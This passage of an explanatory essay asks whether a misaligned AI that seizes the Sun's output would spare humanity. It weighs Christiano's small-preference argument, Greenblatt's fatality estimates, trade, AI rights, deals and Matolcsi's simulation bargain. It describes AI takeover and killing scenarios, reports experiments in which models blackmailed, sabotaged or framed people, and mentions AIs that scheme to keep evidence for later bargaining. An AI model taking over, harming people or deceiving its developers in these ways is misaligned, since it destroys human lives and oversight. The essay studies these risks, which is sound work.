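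Farm animals complicate the evidence from human behaviour. People spend money on animal welfare but much more on meat. Christiano answers that we kill cows because it gets us something we want, and that we would not kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit. His argument therefore works only if the AI has no strong use for whatever would keep people alive.

### What a small weight would pay for

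A simple example shows how small the weight on human survival could be. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real AI. Suppose an AI scores outcomes by

*U* = *s* + *wh*,

where *s* is the share of the Sun's output that it keeps for its own projects, *h* is 1 if today's 8 billion people survive and 0 if they don't, and *w* is the weight it gives to their survival. If keeping them alive takes a share *c* of the Sun's output, the AI's score changes by *w* − *c*. It keeps them alive if *w* is greater than *c*.

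Leaving Earth its natural sunlight takes a fraction *c* = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Supplying only the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The true minimum is higher, because people need that energy as food, and most of the power used to grow food is lost. If lamps turn half their power into light and crops store 1 per cent of that light as food, feeding everyone takes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ watts, or about 4 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

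An AI with a weight of one trillionth would not leave Earth its sunlight, because its weight is 450 times too small. But it would be willing to give people up to 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts, or about 48 kilowatts each. The lamps would use less than half of that, leaving the rest for everything else. People could live in sealed habitats, though the oceans outside would freeze.

A larger weight would not necessarily save the natural Earth either. An AI with a weight of one billionth would let sunlight keep reaching Earth if people had no other way to survive. If habitats were possible, the AI would choose them, because they would achieve the same *h* with about a thousandth of the resources. It would then leave Earth as it is only if it also cared about the planet, or about people's wish to go on living there, enough to outweigh the extra resources required.

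Soares would reject the assumption that *h* stands for the survival of people alive now. He expects any term in an AI's values that sounds like this to refer to something else, which the AI could satisfy better with other beings. The size of *w* would then be irrelevant. In Christiano's own argument, *w* could also be negative, in which case the AI would give up a small amount of resources to be rid of us.

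The example leaves out delay. For an AI that measures its resources in galaxies, Earth's sunlight is a negligible part of the total, and losing a month matters more. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs will eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, which are brains scanned and run as software, might take a trillionth or less. An AI with very little concern for people could therefore boil the oceans and still act on that concern by keeping people in a shelter or on a computer.

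### Whether trained values carry over

If training to please people leaves some real concern for them, that concern has to hold in situations unlike the training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested a modest version of this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option in 22 per cent of cases on average.

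Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more data. The researchers then tried conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These look much less like the test, but 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the refusal examples. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour.

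In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

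This gives Christiano some support, because it shows that training can teach more than a habit tied to one kind of scene. Other results make it unclear what the models have learned. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the documents, models' answers about what Claude believes also differed from their answers about what they themselves believe. Their good values may belong partly to a character they don't always play.

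Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on the documents. Developers may be able to use this to steer a model, but it also fits Soares's view that the same good behaviour in training is compatible with several underlying values, only some of which would be good for us.

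By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can therefore learn less about why a model acts kindly from reading what it writes.

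These experiments count how often a model does wrong under pressure. They don't measure anything like *w*, because a model's failure rate doesn't show whether it would give up a tiny share of its resources for people. Many humans would fail a test of temptation and still pay a trillionth of their income to save a species. A model could also pass every test and care about nothing except passing. Kutasov and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

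### Deaths in a takeover

Christiano thinks an AI would probably care a little about people, but he put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of them at around 50 per cent. He thinks a wholly indifferent AI might kill people, but considers this less likely than several other ways they could die.

Christiano thinks a war between AIs is the most likely reason a trace of kindness would fail to protect people. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to AIs as a group, but an AI that pauses while its rivals keep growing can lose nearly everything. If two rivals each double their industry every week, the one that pauses for a week to protect people ends up half the size of the other. Rapid industrialisation could then ruin Earth's climate as a by-product, which Christiano considers more plausible and much more important than a Dyson sphere. Soares doesn't expect long fights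 over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, that AI could pause to protect people without being overtaken by a rival.

Weak AIs might also kill many people during the takeover. They might threaten humans to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or they might find no way other than killing to stop humans from fighting back. A trace of kindness would not prevent this, since the AI's success would be at stake. Some AIs might also have preferences that conflict with human survival. For example, they might want Earth in particular as a data centre, be unwilling to accept any delay, or dislike people.

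In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, and about a one in three chance of killing everyone. He later added that he thought mass death less likely, with perhaps a 40 per cent chance that more than half of people would die and a 20 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent would.

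His notes for Redwood Research give a fuller calculation, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. He also counts as deaths any cases where people are changed against their will into something very different, so his estimate covers much of what Soares fears.

Greenblatt estimates an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that a small motive fails at about 20 per cent, because the AI is impatient, is in a race with others, or never starts such a minor project. This gives a roughly 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. He also allows a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motive, worth over a thousandth of the AI's resources. After adjusting for this and for AIs that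 don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. AIs that actively want to kill people add a 4 per cent chance of extinction, and the takeover itself adds about 5 per cent.

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85 per cent chance that an AI would care at least a little. One reader, who accepted much of his reasoning, put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Substituting that figure and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged raises the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people to around 90 per cent. The reader thought there was only about a 1 per cent chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences it got from training. Most of the rest of the reader's estimate came from possible trade with aliens who would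 want humans kept alive, and Greenblatt's 85 per cent also includes motives that come from trade.

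## Whether humans could trade for their survival

An AI could trade with people without caring about them. One whose only goal was to make paperclips would let sunlight reach Earth if people could offer it something worth more to it than the light. In the thread that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky compares such a trade to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault values the cookie at more than $77, he won't pay that much when he can buy one for less elsewhere.

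### Comparative advantage

Hopes for trade often rest on comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. In Freedonia, 10 hot dogs take 6 hours of work and 15 buns take 4. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. Without trade, Freedonia works 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours and Sylvania works 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50.

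Now suppose Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both countries still get what they wanted and both work less, although Freedonia is faster at both jobs. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs for one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it needs for one. The price of two buns per hot dog is between those rates, so both countries gain from the trade.

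Yudkowsky accepts all this but points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour goes on existing and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia might take Sylvania's land. Suppose each hour of work in either country uses one unit of sunlight. Trade then saves Freedonia one unit, while seizing Sylvania's sunlight would bring in at least 50, minus whatever the conquest uses up. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than conquest. It also doesn't imply that people could turn Earth's sunlight into more of what an AI values than the AI itself could, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

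Soares gives two historical examples. Europeans in America could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land was. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but their owners sent many of them to glue factories because their work no longer paid for their keep. Soares adds that an AI might not keep even a useful trading partner, because it would gain by rearranging people's atoms into a better one once it could.

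The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful about trade, but his argument has the same weak point. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, provided that something limits AI without limiting people. His main candidate is computing power. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value an hour and a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour in electrical engineering, it makes sense to use the AI as an engineer and have the human see the patient.

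Energy is different because people need it too. Smith writes that if more energy always yields more computing, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He thinks something similar happened to horses, because city land and people's time had become too valuable to use on them even as their food got cheaper. When he republished the post in 2026, he added that the real economic danger is AI using up the land and energy people need, and he called for laws to prevent this. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise notes that comparative advantage does not guarantee wages above any particular level.

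An AI that encloses the Sun is presumably short of energy, so Smith's argument is weakest in the case that worries Yudkowsky.

### Property rights, the cost of conflict and early deals

Other replies involve making conquest unattractive. Mohseni (2026) discusses one from the economist Robin Hanson in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values. Under such a law, people could live on income from what they own, as pensioners do, even if nobody wanted their labour.

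In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Under present law, a company can shut down or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes. They think this gives both a capable AI and people a reason to attack first. In their model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 points to the attacker, and a round of honest trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has gained 5,001 points, more than it would from a successful attack.

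The paper leaves out discounting, on the grounds that including it would generally just mean more rounds are needed for trade to be the better choice. This holds only if both sides are very patient. If a trader values each round 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of 3-point rounds is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 points, and attacking is still the better choice.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that war is wasteful. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both do better under any division that gives each of them more than that. But the most an AI would leave to people shrinks as it gets stronger. If it wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a share *d*, it expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and will leave people at most 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). This falls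 to zero if the AI is certain to win and the war would destroy nothing. Salib and Goldstein agree that if such an AI also had no use for human labour, people would die with or without rights in place.

Some researchers want to make deals with AIs while the AIs are still unsure that a takeover would succeed. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the debate. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks a misaligned AI might prefer a deal to an attempted takeover. Developers could, for example, offer it money or computing power in exchange for evidence that it has been deceiving them.

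An AI would have reason to doubt such an offer, because researchers often deceive models in tests. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research and two colleagues suggest that companies mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate AIs they have deceived. It's also unclear what AIs want. Ryan Greenblatt and Anthropic's Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, but offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objection to Fish. Paying for confessions could backfire, since a model might scheme and keep the evidence to sell later.

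Humans might also be unable to offer enough. Suppose an AI values every watt equally, has a 1 per cent chance of seizing the Sun's whole output, and has nothing to lose by trying. It would refuse any offer below 1 per cent of that output, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts, which is almost 200 billion times what humanity uses now. People could only promise to provide that much in the distant future. An AI with modest goals might settle for something people already have.

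People would also need the AI to keep its side of the deal after it became stronger. Mohseni models this as a commitment problem in which people who expect worse terms later will halt AI development while they can, even when both sides would do better if the AI could commit to a fair division. He recommends building ways to bind AIs to their commitments before people lose the power to halt them, though these would have to work on an AI that may outthink whoever enforces the deal.

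Mohseni also derives a condition that shows which of these replies could survive the construction of a Dyson sphere. Let *x* be the share of resources people need to stay as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them will leave them that much only if

*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*,

where 1 − *θ* is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human help and *γ* is the fraction that people could make it lose if bargaining failed. An AI that can enclose the Sun probably needs no human help, so 1 − *θ* is zero and only *γ* remains.

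If people need the sunlight that falls on Earth, *x* is at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the AI to lose more than it gains by taking that light, people would have to be able to reduce its power by more than 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, over 8,000 times humanity's present energy use. That is still a tiny share of the AI's output, so even a slight risk of lasting damage to the sphere could make Earth's light not worth taking. The risk of losses from conflict is therefore the strongest reply at this stage, but it fails if the AI can disarm or kill people before it builds the sphere, as Soares expects.

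Property rights would then depend on who enforced them. AIs protecting their property from one another might keep a law that also covers people, but they could just as well agree on one that doesn't. Mohseni argues that if another AI enforces the law, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them. If the law is instead a constraint built into the AI, it is a form of alignment. An early deal would also survive only if the AI were aligned, because by this stage people could no longer punish it for breaking the deal.

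### Energy encryption

In his 2007 talk, Omohundro suggested "energy encryption" as a way for a weak AI to make robbing it pointless. The weak system scrambles free energy, such as starlight, using a key that only it has. If a stronger system attacks, the weak one destroys the key, and the energy becomes useless to the attacker. The stronger system then does better by trading.

The idea relies on the fact that knowing how energy is arranged can help someone get more work out of it. An attacker without the key would find the scrambled energy about as useful as heat. Salib and Goldstein mention similar strategies humans could use, such as an automatic system that would destroy resources after an AI takeover, as a retreating army burns its own crops.

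Encryption can protect energy that people have already stored, but not sunlight that has yet to reach them. An AI with collectors closer to the Sun would take that light first. The Sun gives off as much energy in 14 milliseconds as Earth receives from it in a year, so the AI would have little reason to bargain even for a full year of stored sunlight. The defenders would also have to destroy the key before a much faster opponent could stop them. The method looks more useful between AIs of similar strength, where one side's stored energy would be worth bargaining for.

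### Matolcsi's ten planets

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that someone other than the threatened humans could reward the AI for sparing them. He imagines that humans somewhere build a superintelligence that shares their values and settle a large part of the universe. They use a small share of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated society, they watch what it does.

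The AI passes the simulators' test if it prevents rival AIs, otherwise leaves people unharmed, and rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. The simulators then give it ten planets in the real universe. The best an AI can expect if it fails is a server to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability it gives to this. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it isn't. The expected gain is

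10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1,

which is positive if *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This assumes that the AI values every real planet equally and gives no value to a simulated planet or to the server.

It may seem that the humans could raise *p* as high as they liked by running more simulations. Suppose they succeed in a fraction *q* of worlds like ours, a misaligned AI takes over in the rest, and each successful world runs *N* simulations. If the AI gives every copy of its situation equal weight, then *p* = *qN* / (*qN* + 1 − *q*), and the condition *p* > 1/11 becomes

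10*Nq* > 1 − *q*.

Here 10*N* is the total number of planets given away in each successful world. Giving ten planets to each of a million AIs therefore has the same effect as giving ten million planets to one. Soares and several other readers objected that the simulations are unnecessary to the argument and only the planets given away matter. Matolcsi agrees if the AI maximizes expected utility, but would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over may not reason that way.

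This makes the proposal a form of acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Humans give up planets in the worlds where they succeed, and AIs spare Earth in the worlds where they take over. Unlike Christiano's argument from small preferences, the proposal does not require the AI to be kind. An AI that maximizes paperclips spares Earth because it expects more paperclips that way.

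Soares had already argued that decision theory would not make a paperclip-maximising AI share the universe with people. One of his points was that a sensible AI ignores threats, since giving in would invite more of them. Matolcsi replies that he is not making a threat, because AIs that cooperate get a reward and those that don't still get a server.

### What Soares and Matolcsi dispute

Matolcsi and Soares disagree most about how often humans succeed. Soares reasons in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches. Someone can give humanity a 20 per cent chance without thinking that people succeed in 20 per cent of branches, because the outcome may already be nearly fixed and we may not know which way. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, it happens in one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². That is several hundred times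 Bostrom's figure for the number of reachable stars, so the survivors could not obtain even one star for the losers by trading everything they had.

Matolcsi answers that the AI should consider every civilisation roughly like ours, including those whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago. He and Greenblatt also argue that chance events, such as who is born or falls ill, must affect the outcome by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵, because otherwise Soares's work on AI safety could hardly matter. Soares replies that it makes sense to work on a problem even if its outcome may already be settled, as long as you don't know which way. He agrees that 75 coin tosses starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough, but thinks people in such distant branches would have many lost worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

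How often humans must succeed for the trade to work depends on how much the AI loses by sparing Earth. If it loses only one planet, and each successful world hands over 10¹⁴ planets (a millionth of 10²⁰), humans need to succeed in only about one world in 10¹⁴. But Matolcsi accepts that sparing people might also delay the AI, which would lose about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe for each year of delay. If the survivors give up one ten-millionth of their resources, humans would have to succeed in about one world in 500 to make up for a one-year delay. With Christiano's estimate of a month's delay, the figure is about one in 6,000.

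Soares also objected that there are too many possible AI goals to pay for. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would struggle to work out which kinds of AI had killed people in other worlds. Matolcsi replies that the simulators can see what each simulated AI wants and pay it in that. If their simulations produce AIs with different goals in about the same proportions as reality does, each AI can expect payment in something it values. In a later discussion about a possible bet, Matolcsi persuaded Soares to give up a related argument, that simulators could not aim their payments at AIs likely to exist. Soares called that argument "straightforwardly incorrect", though at least one reader thought it was right.

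The trade also depends on survivors being willing to give up planets to save people elsewhere, and they might prefer to use those planets for something else. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, so trading for Earth's survival elsewhere would be a bad deal. Matolcsi says he would give up part of his own share, and that a small minority of like-minded people could provide enough. Other readers doubted that he could bind his future self, and compared him to a child who vows to spend any later fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult would usually keep such a promise if it took only one part in a hundred million of the fortune.

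Another reader suggested that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own to convince its younger self that it could safely ignore people. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources, and that the two sides would really be competing on how much they offer. An AI that values every planet equally would not give up more than one planet to gain one, but some humans would give up far more to save Earth.

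The exchange persuaded Soares that a meaningful share of powerful aliens might honour bargains like Matolcsi's, but he still expects more of them to act on whim. He thinks an AI might sell copies of human minds to nearby aliens, who would be more likely to do something weird with them than something nice. Matolcsi thinks his argument is a strong reason not to put the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80 per cent. He doesn't think it makes people safe, because an AI might dismiss the idea of simulators. An AI might also kill a great many people while taking over, because it would value a better chance of winning the universe far more than the planets it would forfeit for those deaths.
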